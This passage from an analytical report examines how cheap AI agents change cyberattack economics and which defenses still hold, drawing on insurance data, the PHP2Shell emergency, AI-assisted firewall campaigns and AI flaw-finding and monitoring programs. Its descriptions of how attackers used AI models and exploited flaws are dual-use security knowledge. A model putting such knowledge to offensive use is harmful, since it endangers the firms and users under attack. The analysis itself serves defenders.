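Account recovery is another way around a passkey, because sites need some way to let people back in when they lose their phones. When Google showed phone prompts to a random sample of ordinary users, who were free to skip them, only 35% completed them. Doerfler and colleagues explain that Google sometimes accepts weaker proof during recovery, such as the account's creation date, but then asks for several proofs in a row.

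Suppose a company's help desk grants one in 100 fraudulent reset requests. An attacker who makes 100 independent requests has a 63% chance of getting into an account, even if every employee uses a passkey.

### Closing other routes

Attackers who exploit software flaws often don't need to log in. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, assessed the five measures required for Cyber Essentials, a British government security certificate: firewalls, safe configuration, access control, malware protection and patching. It checked 200 flaws, chosen at random from about 10,500 disclosed over two years, against the systems of four small firms, including a hotel and a web developer. Of the 137 flaws that affected at least one firm, the measures protected fully against 95, partly against 40 and not at all against two.

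The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), cites this research as evidence that the measures protect against 99% of flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet. That figure seems to include flaws that the measures only partly cover. For 38 of the 40 partly covered flaws, the firm would be safe only after the software's maker released a fix. The researchers also assumed that firms install fixes promptly and correctly.

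A patch stops an attack on the flaw it fixes, however often the attacker tries. It doesn't stop attacks on flaws that only the attacker knows about, and agents are making those cheaper to find.

Taking a service off the internet also protects against unknown flaws, because outsiders can't reach the service to exploit them. A company can do this with a test server or a firewall's control panel, but an online shop has to let strangers visit its website.

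*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies by Woods and Seymour, concludes that reducing what attackers can reach was the most effective measure and prompt patching the second most effective. One of the studies, by the insurance broker Marsh, compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. The table gives some of Marsh's results.

| Measure | How many times less likely a firm was to claim |
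|---|---|
| Hardening systems, for example by removing unneeded functions | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers for signs of attack | 2.23 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| MFA | 1.44 |

In another insurer's data from the review, firms using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim as other firms. New flaws in such software are rarely fixed. According to Cisco Talos, nearly 40% of the 100 most targeted flaws affect unsupported systems, and 32% are more than ten years old.

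MFA looks far less effective in Marsh's data than in Microsoft's, but the two results may be compatible. In Marsh's data, companies with MFA were 1.44 times less likely to make a claim, which means about 31% fewer claims. MFA would have about that effect if 31% of claims began with a stolen login and it stopped 99% of those attacks. The review suggests another explanation, that companies introduce MFA inconsistently. This would reduce its effect because an attacker needs only one useful account without it.

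### Limiting the damage

A firm can also limit what an intruder gains from a break-in. Irregular recommends designing systems so that "a foothold should not yield full access".

Under least privilege, each account can do only what its owner's job requires. If a bookkeeper's account opens only the invoices, an attacker can steal the bookkeeper's password 100 times and still see only the invoices. The protection fails if the attacker finds an administrator's password. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report on the break-ins at more than 600 firewalls, describes at least one network whose main administrator account had a password that was either weak or also used on the firewall.

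Network segmentation divides a network into parts with barriers between them. It holds up much better against cheap, repeated attempts if defenders notice the attacker's failures. Suppose an attacker has to pass three barriers, and each attempt on a barrier costs $4 and succeeds one time in ten. If the attacker can keep trying at each barrier, passing all three costs $120 on average. If the defenders notice every failure and throw the attacker out of the network, the attacker has to start again from the first barrier each time, and the average cost rises to $4,440.

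AWS recommends segmentation but doesn't measure how well it works. Cisco Talos says intruders who log in with a real employee's password tend to open systems outside the employee's role and run commands at odd times, so defenders may be able to notice them.

Backups let a firm restore its files after an attacker locks or destroys them. An attacker can't destroy an offline copy over the network, however many attempts they make. A backup server connected to the network is much less safe, and AWS found that the attackers in the firewall campaign targeted such servers. AWS recommends isolating them and keeping copies that even an administrator can't change.

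In one study covered by Woods and Seymour's review, victims with backups were about as likely to pay a ransom as victims without them. But victims who could actually recover paid less often than those who couldn't (65% of cases compared with 84%), and paid a smaller share of the initial demand (38% compared with 54%). If those shares of the demand are averages among victims who paid, and both groups faced equal demands, the ability to recover cut the attackers' average income per victim by about 45%. Backups don't stop a thief from publishing stolen files, however.

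### Did the defenses block attackers or divert them?

Nearly all the studies of these defenses date from a time when skilled attackers were scarce. An attacker with time for only ten firms might skip one that looked difficult and attack another. The skipped firm would appear well protected in the insurance data, even if its defenses would have failed against a serious attempt. An attacker whose agents can try both firms has less reason to skip either.

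A firm's risk is roughly the number of serious attempts it faces multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. A defense that blocks attackers lowers the chance of success, while one that diverts them lowers the number of attempts. Insurance claims reflect only the combined effect of these two changes.

DSIT cites a finding that organizations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same insurance policy. Part of that gap could exist because certified firms faced fewer attempts, and that part would disappear if agents attacked all firms equally often. For example, if certified firms faced 60% fewer attempts and each attempt was half as likely to succeed, they would make 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 times as many claims as the others, which matches the 80% reduction. With equal attempts, they would make only 50% fewer claims. Under other assumptions, the remaining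 reduction could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

The certified organizations may also have been safer for other reasons. In DSIT's surveys, 606 current or former certificate holders rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, while 516 organizations that had never held a certificate rated theirs at 3.7. About three-quarters of the current or former holders had also taken further precautions. But 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, so a certificate doesn't always indicate an unusually careful firm.

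The certificate doesn't guarantee safety either. *Mind the security gap* notes that some British organizations suffered high-profile break-ins while certified. The basic version of the certificate relies on self-assessment.

Simple comparisons can make good security look harmful. Banks and other financial firms have strong defenses but still suffer many attacks, because criminals want what they have. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* how simple statistics can produce spurious results of this kind. Simple comparisons can also make a defense look more helpful than it is. Woods and Seymour's review mentions a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help restore files, so the firms that used it were probably better prepared in general.

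Studies that begin with an attack already under way are more informative about blocking.

| Evidence | What it measures | Can it separate blocking from diverting? |
|---|---|---|
| Such and colleagues | Whether defenses cover known flaws, on paper | It measures only blocking, without real attackers |
| Doerfler and colleagues | Attacks that reached a login challenge | Partly, because attackers who gave up count as stopped |
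| Meyer and colleagues, leaked passwords | Attacks on accounts with MFA | Mostly, but some attackers may have given up |
| Meyer and colleagues, all accounts | Takeovers with and without MFA | No |
| Insurance studies | Claims with and without a measure | No |

Studies of past break-ins reflect how real attackers behave, but they leave out the attacks that defenses stopped. For example, *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examines 45 incident reports to see whether the measures required for Cyber Essentials certification could have prevented the attacks.

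Microsoft's figures allow an estimate of how much of MFA's protection comes from blocking attacks. Across all accounts, those with MFA were about 127 times less likely to be compromised. When attackers tried a leaked password on an account with MFA, about one attack in 69 succeeded. If such attacks always succeed without MFA, blocking makes a compromise 69 times less likely. The remaining factor of 1.8 could come from attackers choosing other accounts or from MFA users being more careful. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples, but it suggests that MFA would still stop most password attacks if attackers no longer avoided the accounts that use it.

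### Agents against hardened targets

Recent campaigns are a more direct test because the attackers used AI. AWS says the attackers in the firewall campaign got in through control panels open to the internet and weak passwords without MFA. AWS saw no sign that they had exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

Inside the victims' networks, the attackers mostly failed when they tried anything difficult. They recorded in their notes that the owners had patched services and closed connections. For one victim, they concluded that the key systems were "well-protected".

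The attackers then moved on to easier targets. The patches and closed connections had blocked particular attempts, but we don't know whether those networks would have withstood a longer attack. AWS judged the attackers' own skill to be low to medium and found that they couldn't adapt when the AI's plans failed. The campaign ended in February 2026, and by the autumn the Cairn agents could look for another way in when the first one failed.

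The DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied did not succeed against vulnerable n8n systems because the only forms it found on them required a login. Repeating the same attack would not have removed that requirement.

The same hacker was more persistent when working by hand, and attacked a government body in Malaysia over several days. An attacker who wants a particular organization's data may not move on to an easier victim.

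The Cairn campaign could provide a better test. By Reuters' figures, roughly 1,100 of the sites its agents attacked were not breached. Comparing their defenses with those of the sites that were breached would be much less open to the objection that attackers had avoided the well-defended ones.

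## Which defenses assumed that attackers were few?

Some defenses, such as offline backups, protect equally well against ten attempts or 10,000. But firms have also relied on defenses that only slowed attackers down, or on attackers having more worthwhile uses for their time. That often worked while attacks required skilled people. Agents weaken some of these defenses much more than others.

### Being small or obscure

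Most organizations have got by on what Murphy and Stone call a form of "security by obscurity". A large company with a forgotten server can also rely on obscurity. In March 2017, the makers of Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The credit reporting company Equifax patched its known systems within days but missed an old application. Attackers broke in that May and took records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Murphy and Stone think that less motivated attackers might not have found the server before someone replaced it.

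Agents make that kind of search cheaper. Murphy and Stone expect AI to go through scans of the internet automatically and match the results with public records. A campaign in October 2026 shows that who owns a system may matter little at this stage. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes findings by the security company Dream, which blames a Chinese group. The attackers used a search engine for internet-connected equipment to find about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed the list to 240 by country and software version, and broke into 24. Dream found that they had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and installed Claude Code, though it's unclear how much of the work AI did.

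The attackers seem to have checked who owned the 24 firewalls only after breaking in. On 22 of them, they installed a way to return later and did nothing more. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government. Being unimportant didn't protect the owners of the 22 from a break-in, but it spared them further attention, at least for the time being. If agents make the next stage cheap too, the attackers could return to the 22.

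A firm with very little to steal is a poor target even at $50 per break-in. The 2025 insurance data were mixed on whether criminals were moving toward smaller firms.

Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to fear arrest less, because AI will make them harder to identify. Investigators often recognize a group by the code it reuses or the hours it works, but an agent can write new code and work around the clock. Agents leave their own traces, though. Dream blamed a Chinese group partly because of the AI models the attackers used.

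### Patching within weeks

Firms could tolerate a long patch window, the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when they fix it on their systems, because attackers usually took a while to use the flaw. In 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry worm about a month before anyone publicly demonstrated an exploit and two months before the worm appeared. Any firm that installed the fix within those two months was safe, but WannaCry still caused more than $4 billion in losses.

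Attackers have since become much faster. Google's security company Mandiant reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Defenders did not keep up. Verizon's 2025 report found that organizations fully repaired only 54% of the exploited flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar equipment, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

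The table shows what this means for a population that repairs its systems at a constant rate. The middle column uses the rate from the work-averse model, in which owners repair 90% of systems within six months. The last column assumes that owners work ten times as fast.

| First attack after disclosure | Still vulnerable, 90% repaired in six months | Still vulnerable, 90% repaired in 18 days |
|---|---|---|
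| 63 days | 45% | 0.04% |
| 5 days | 94% | 53% |
| Same day | 100% | 100% |

Patching ten times as fast would have almost eliminated the risk when attackers took 63 days to exploit a flaw, but it leaves more than half of the systems open to attack when they take five days. Most British businesses don't have a policy of patching within two weeks.

These figures measure the time to the first known attack anywhere, and most firms wouldn't face one that soon. Most of the fall from 63 days to five happened before agents could write exploits, so slow patching was already risky. Agents could shorten the remaining delay, since in the tests described earlier they typically produced working exploits in minutes or hours.

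### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, a large part of the web had to patch at once because roughly 70% of websites run the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. That decision relied on exploits being hard to write. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits for the two flaws now called PHP2Shell.

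The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, arranged for the biggest web hosts to get the fixes before it published them on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to October 17, four days before publication. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that on October 21 its software blocked an attack on a customer's server almost three hours before the flaws appeared in the public register. Firms that hadn't received the early fixes couldn't have patched in time to stop these attempts.

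Attempts to exploit the PHP bug then rose into the millions by October 22, according to Cloudflare's count in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, but Japanese banks still went offline. On October 22, a day after the fix came out, about 41 million PHP services on the internet (about 98%) still ran affected versions and about 1 million ran a fixed one, according to figures from the scanning company Censys in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026).

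They mostly escaped because the flaws were hard to exploit on a real server. Modern systems place the parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory, and an exploit of this type has to work out where they are. Many of the exploits shared online didn't work, and others worked only in a lab. The security company VulnCheck found a way around the protection but said it was far from trivial. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at Expel, told Greig that the protection isn't a significant barrier to a determined attacker but does hinder mass attacks.

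By October 26, nobody had reported mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to exploit. Sophos withdrew an early report of a real break-in, and Unit 42 withdrew its early claim that an attack on a European government agency had involved PHP2Shell.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a tally from another company's decoys, had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes by October 28. That rate, about one success per 100,000 attempts, is a poor guide to the risk from a capable attacker because most of the attempts probably used exploits that could never have worked. Both successes came from one internet address within 90 minutes of each other, so at least one attacker had an exploit that worked more than once.

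### An open invitation

James Pavur, a security researcher, tested whether amateurs with AI could do the same. He put the key to $500 worth of bitcoin on a vulnerable PHP server that cost $2.50 a month, and invited everyone to steal it (Pavur, 2026, *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*). During the ten hours for which he had good records, substantive attempts came from about 20,000 internet addresses. In the challenge's roughly 26 hours, two people got the server to run the program that revealed the key, and only one managed to read the result.

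Pavur concludes that relatively unskilled attackers with AI can't yet exploit flaws of this kind. The experiment supports that conclusion for casual attackers, but it is weaker evidence about attackers with money to spend, because a $500 prize shared among 20,000 contestants is worth 2.5 cents each, which buys very few tokens. Nearly everybody failed, yet the server still lost its bitcoin in about a day. The winner also published an explanation of the attack, which makes the next one cheaper.

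The firewall campaign that Dream investigated also used PHP2Shell and succeeded. Most of the break-ins happened on October 23 and 24, two or three days after the fix. The attackers had written their own version of the exploit for one make of firewall and combined it with a second flaw to take full control.

*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by October 30 attackers had taken over firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, but no sites running WordPress, a popular program for building websites. This is probably because firewalls of the same model and version are nearly identical, while websites run on servers with many different settings. Once the attackers had worked out how to take over one firewall, they could use the same method on others.

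PHP users will be dealing with these flaws for a long time. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. In November, researchers disclosed another flaw that reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Murphy and Stone had warned in general terms that one flaw often means similar ones nearby, and that AI can help attackers find a replacement when a patch closes the first.

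In 2025, Schneier on Security argued that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch, or on attackers being unable to exploit a flaw whose details were secret. The PHP emergency only partly supports this. Secrecy gave the biggest hosts time to install the fixes, and Whittaker thinks it prevented many break-ins. Most other owners had at least a week to patch because the flaws were difficult to exploit. But the owners of 24 firewalls had only two or three days, and nobody can tell in advance which flaws will be difficult to exploit.

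### Puzzles, limits and unusual software

Websites also try to make automated attacks tedious with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that should be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the photos that contain a bus. CAPTCHAs relied on human attention being scarce, but attackers have long been able to buy it cheaply. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that some services paid people in low-wage countries to solve the puzzles and charged customers about $1 per thousand.

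Paying a tenth of a cent to have a CAPTCHA solved can still hurt an attacker with thin margins. The credential-stuffing run described earlier made a profit of $1,188 from a million attempts. Paying people to solve a CAPTCHA for each attempt would have cost $1,000 and cut the profit to $188. For an attacker whose agent costs $4 per target, solving a CAPTCHA adds 0.025% to the cost.

Software can now solve many of these puzzles. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) used an ordinary image-recognition model to solve all the Google picture puzzles they tried. They also found that Google relied heavily on visitors' cookies and browsing history to decide whom to trust. Those checks may remain useful for longer than the puzzles, although an attacker can build up a convincing history.

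Many sites also limit how many attempts can come from one internet address. This still works well against crude attacks. GreyNoise counted 414 attacking addresses, averaging about 500 PHP2Shell attempts each. Blocking each address after ten attempts would have stopped at least 98% of the attempts. But the attacker who succeeded needed only nine web requests each time, and attackers can spread larger numbers of attempts over rented home connections.

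Delays add much more to the cost of an attack by people than to the cost of one by agents. If a site imposes a ten-minute wait after each failure, 100 attempts take almost 17 hours. Paying a person $60 an hour to do nothing else during that time would cost about $1,000. An agent is billed by the token, so it costs almost nothing while it waits. The delay still gives defenders almost 17 hours to notice the attempts, but this helps mainly if the firm is monitoring them.

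Unusual or custom-built software also protected firms, because an attacker had to spend time learning how it worked and couldn't use that knowledge against anyone else. AI reduces that time, as it did in the Cairn and GRUB1 break-ins.

The second part of the protection still holds, because the attacker has to recover the whole cost of finding the flaw from one victim. But a custom program may have more flaws, because fewer people have checked it. Whether custom software makes a firm safer therefore depends on how much it costs to find those flaws, and that cost is falling.

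### Text-message codes

Entering a code sent by text message proves that somebody has the owner's phone or has persuaded the owner to share the code. In live phishing, a fake site collects the victim's password and code, and the attacker enters both on the real site before the code expires. This used to require a person on hand, which limited how many victims an attacker could handle, but phishing software already automates the relay. An agent could also talk to the victim, for instance by posing as the fraud department of the victim's bank and answering questions.

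In the Google study described earlier, text-message codes stopped 96% of phishers' attempts and 76% of targeted attackers' attempts. A criminal who had tricked 10,000 people into giving up their passwords would get into 400 accounts at the phishers' success rate and 2,400 at the targeted attackers' rate. Nobody has shown that agents match those targeted attackers.

Login codes sent by text message still work against a criminal who has a leaked password but no contact with its owner, as in most credential stuffing. Making more attempts doesn't help that criminal read a text message on someone else's phone. A firm that hasn't yet moved to passkeys is much better off with these codes than with passwords alone.

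### Training people to spot phishing

Firms train their employees to recognize phishing emails. This used to be easy because mass phishing emails were generic and often badly written, but language models can now tailor each one.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Generic emails got 12% of recipients to click on a link. Emails personalized by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true figures could differ by about 20 points, but the gap between generic and personalized emails is too large to be chance.

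Training doesn't come close to making up for that. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) describes the largest recent trial, in which more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, were sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for an email had a failure rate on later tests that was under two percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent very little time on the training material.

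The content of the email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a link about a supposed change to the vacation policy. So an attacker who tries several stories can gain many more clicks than training prevents. If 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees would fall for an email and training cuts that to 83, an attacker who needs one password still has many more victims than necessary.

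Training therefore depended on attackers being few, and wasn't very effective even then. Training may be more useful for teaching employees to report suspicious messages. Blocking a whole campaign after one report becomes harder when every email is different, although the emails may still share a sender or a link. Firms can also rely less on employees' judgment by requiring them to call a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. This can stop the fraud even if the email fools the bookkeeper.

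### When ten times as many alerts arrive

In most security systems, software raises alerts and a human analyst decides which ones matter. Irregular, which sells security work, expects this human review to fail first as attacks become cheap, because the number of alerts will grow while the number of analysts stays the same.

Suppose a firm receives 160 alerts a day and has five analysts who can each check 40, or 200 in all, so the team has time to spare. If alerts grow tenfold to 1,600, the team falls behind by 1,400 a day, and after one five-day week the backlog is 7,000. If the analysts work through the alerts in order, they will take 35 working days to reach the newest one, and by then an intruder has probably finished.

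The team could instead give up on the backlog and check a random 200 alerts a day, or one in eight. An intruder who sets off three alerts would then have a 67% chance of escaping notice. Discarding nine alerts in ten would work much better, since it would bring the number back to 160, but only if the discarded alerts didn't include the real intrusion.

Overloaded analysts weaken other defenses too. In the earlier example of a network with three barriers, the attacker's average cost falls from $4,440 to about $306 if the defenders notice only one failure in eight.

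The attacker can also overload the analysts deliberately. Each alert in this example takes an analyst 12 minutes, which costs the firm $12 at $60 an hour. A $4 attempt that sets off five alerts therefore uses $60 of analyst time, even if it fails.

People who handle reports of software flaws have the same problem. Finding a flaw used to take skill, which kept the number of reports down. Whittaker says the PHP Foundation is getting more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same. False reports also take time away from real ones. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, Sabin (2026) describes a team at the security company Armadin that spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work.

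### Incident responders with no time left

When a firm discovers a break-in, it often calls specialists who investigate the attack and remove the intruder. Few firms employ such people full-time, so many rely on the same specialists. This works only if the firms don't all need help at once.

Incident response was one defense that assumed attackers were few, and by October 2026 it was short of capacity. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases in breaches, many of them between 30% and 100%. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. The shortage continued into November. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a weekend of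 calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, when the response firms that Greg Davison contacted were at capacity.

An increase of 30% is enough to cause this, because the five analysts in the example were already busy 80% of the time and could absorb a rise of only 25% before falling behind. Responders also seem to be spending longer on each case. Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that investigations one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours.

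The survey doesn't show how much of this was due to AI. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, and Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no increase in severe ones. The firms sell security services, and they measured different things, from confirmed breaches to requests for help. Some of the demand came from worried customers, such as Armadin's, who wanted to know whether the PHP flaws affected them. Customers who only need reassurance still take up responders' time, so a scare can delay help for real victims.

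Criminals have run short of people too. Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, told Reuters about an American firm that agreed to pay a ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would be back when it had capacity. That fits the earlier argument that cheap break-ins move the bottleneck to negotiation. The gang's lack of capacity didn't help the firm, which had already been breached and couldn't pay to end the matter.

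### How much each defense depends on scarcity

In the table, a defense is "dependent" if cheap, plentiful attacks remove most of its value, and "partly dependent" if it still stops an important kind of attack. These ratings are judgments, and the evidence is much better for some rows than for others.

| Defense | Depends on scarce attackers? | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Being small or obscure | Dependent | Attackers who want money still skip targets worth less than a break-in costs |
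| Patching within weeks | Dependent | It is still fast enough for flaws that are hard to exploit |
| Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is out | Partly | Large providers can patch first, if nobody else finds the flaw |
| CAPTCHAs | Dependent | They add a small cost, which matters to attacks with thin margins |
| Limits per internet address | Partly | They stop crude, repetitive attacks |
| Unusual or varied software | Partly | An exploit for one system may not work on the next |
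| Text-message codes | Partly | They stop criminals who have only a password |
| Training staff to spot phishing | Dependent | Employees can still report suspicious messages |
| People checking every alert or bug report | Dependent | It works if something reliably filters out most of the false ones |
| Shared incident responders | Dependent | They can still help when few clients need them at once |
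| Passkeys, against fake login pages | Independent | All of it |
| Taking a service off the internet | Independent | All of it, against attackers outside the network |
| Offline backups | Independent | All of it, against the loss of files but not their publication |

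## Can cheap AI defense offset cheap AI attack?

Defenders can use AI agents too. A developer can have agents search a program for flaws before releasing it, and a single fix then protects everyone who uses the program. But if the program is already in use, every operator has to install the fix, and agents have lowered the cost of installing fixes much less than the cost of finding flaws.

Suppose finding and fixing a flaw costs F, and each of N operators spends d on testing and installing the fix. The total is F + dN, which has the same form as the attacker's costs. If F is $10,000 and a million operators each spend half an hour at $60 an hour, the total is just over $30 million. Making finding and fixing the flaw free would save only 0.03% of that. If the developer had found and fixed the flaw before release, the operators would have avoided their $30 million share.

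### Finding flaws

Finding software flaws has become much cheaper. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave makers of important software early access to its Mythos Preview model. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

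Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

| Stage | Flaws by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The program's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
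| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The rows don't form a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review.

Many of the flaws are less serious than Claude judged them to be. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, whose company sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes while its detailed list showed 202. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the data "fishy" and disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Both accept that AI is finding many real flaws.

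### Fixing them

By November 2, maintainers had fixed only 629 (12%) of the flaws reported to them, according to the dashboard. That was up from 421 in about early September, or roughly 100 more a month. At that rate, fixing the other 4,458 would take more than three years. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong or describe flaws that aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

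The main constraint on AI defense is the time people need to review and fix flaws. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design fixes. Companies repairing their own code have patched flaws faster, fixing over 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet program pays security researchers to help fix vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports that a five-day trial found hundreds of possible issues and led to dozens of accepted fixes. Trail of Bits, a participating security company, gives selected projects a week of an engineer's time to write the fixes.

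Anthropic has reported flaws in 680 projects. Paying an engineer $300 an hour to help each project for a week would cost about $8 million in total, compared with more than $4 billion in losses from WannaCry. The projects average seven or eight reported flaws each, so a week might not be enough to fix them all, and there may not be enough qualified engineers.

### Getting the fixes installed

The PHP emergency showed how much the cost of installing a fix can vary. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes upgrading more than 300 websites in 24 hours. If that took one person's work around the clock at $60 an hour, it cost less than $5 a site. Deniz already had a list of which servers ran which version, and software, which the article promotes, to upgrade them automatically. The owner of a single old website may have neither. For three older versions of PHP, the maintainers published only changes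 to the source code, which somebody had to build into a working copy.

PHP also runs on devices whose owners may not know they are using it. Adrian Sanabria gives the example of a 12-year-old home router, though he considers such devices low-risk unless outsiders can reach them.

Installing a fix immediately has its own risks. The Golden Gate Institute cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread computer outages in July 2024. Suppose an untested update has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $20,000 outage, for an expected cost of $100. Five days of testing would remove that risk but leave the firm open to a break-in costing $38,000. Skipping the tests is cheaper if the chance of a break-in is above about 1 in 1,900 per day, which becomes more likely as the number of attackers grows.

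People still disagree about whether the rush to patch PHP was worth its cost. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted.

### What AI monitoring costs

AI could also watch a network for intruders, which would help the overloaded analysts described earlier. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model that reads all of the network's logs with one that reads only a summary of suspicious events, which ordinary software picks out and summarizes.

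Their test network had ten ordinary computers and six industrial controllers. It logged 167 events per second, at about 1,400 tokens each:

167 × 1,400 ≈ 234,000 tokens per second

That comes to about 7.4 trillion tokens a year. At Claude Opus 4.7's June 2026 price of $5 per million tokens, reading them all would cost about $37 million. A summary takes the model about 625 tokens to read and 31 to answer. Sending it one summary every minute would cost about $2,000 a year, roughly 1/18,000 as much.

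The $37 million figure mainly shows what to avoid, since nobody would pay that much to protect ten computers and security software already filters logs. The smaller figure is probably too low. In a test with a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, the summarizing system made 23 calls in seven minutes instead of seven calls. At that rate it would cost about $255 a year, compared with the researchers' estimate of $60. If the estimate for Opus is too low by the same factor, the true cost is over $8,000. In the tests, reading the raw logs cost $31.09 and reading summaries cost a third of a cent, so summarizing was about 9,000 times cheaper.

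Summaries also worked better than raw logs. Even the fastest model would have needed 30 minutes to read the raw logs of an eight-minute attack. Of the 469 actions that GPT-4o mini proposed from raw logs, only 18 were correct, and 313 would have cut off the defenders' own machine. With summaries, it proposed four actions, all correct.

The full system combines fixed rules with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Against an attacker with a stolen administrator password, the full system saved all five protected files, while the rules alone saved none. The rules alone were enough against three simpler attacks.

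These tests favored the defenders in some ways. The attacks followed scripts and didn't adapt to the defense, and one of the 14 main detectors looked for connections to an address already known to belong to the attacker. The cost estimates cover only tokens, not the detectors, the servers that store the logs, or the staff.

Round-the-clock human monitoring at $60 an hour would cost over $525,000 a year, about 60 times as much as the higher estimate for Opus. People would still have to do some of the work. For example, BlueSTAR recommends resetting a stolen administrator password but leaves the reset to a person, because an automatic one could break other services. For a small firm, setting up and maintaining such a system may be a bigger obstacle than the price of tokens.

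### Who gains, and when?

Anthropic expects defenders to gain in the long run because developers will be able to catch flaws before release. The Golden Gate Institute adds that the world spends considerably more on defense than on attack, which helps defenders with systematic work such as searching code. If one search has a 50% chance of finding each of a program's 100 flaws, ten independent searches would miss an average of only 0.1 of them, so attackers using the same model would find almost nothing.

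But repeated searches with the same model probably miss many of the same flaws. After Mozilla had searched Firefox with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had, although the two searches may also have differed in effort. Next year's models may find flaws in a program where this year's found none, and developers keep adding new code.

Guo, Potter and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, though a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. They found that AI had affected attack more than defense. Defenders were using it to detect threats, but not widely to assess and repair flaws. Their review predates Glasswing, but the repair backlog supports their point.

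Anthropic also expects a risky transition, so the main disagreement is over how long it will last. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, while the backlog of reported flaws could take years to clear. Attackers may therefore get models that can find these flaws long before maintainers have fixed them. The Golden Gate Institute thinks rapid change favors attackers because they can try a new tool at once, while defenders must first check that it won't block their own customers. The institute doesn't assume the change will slow down.

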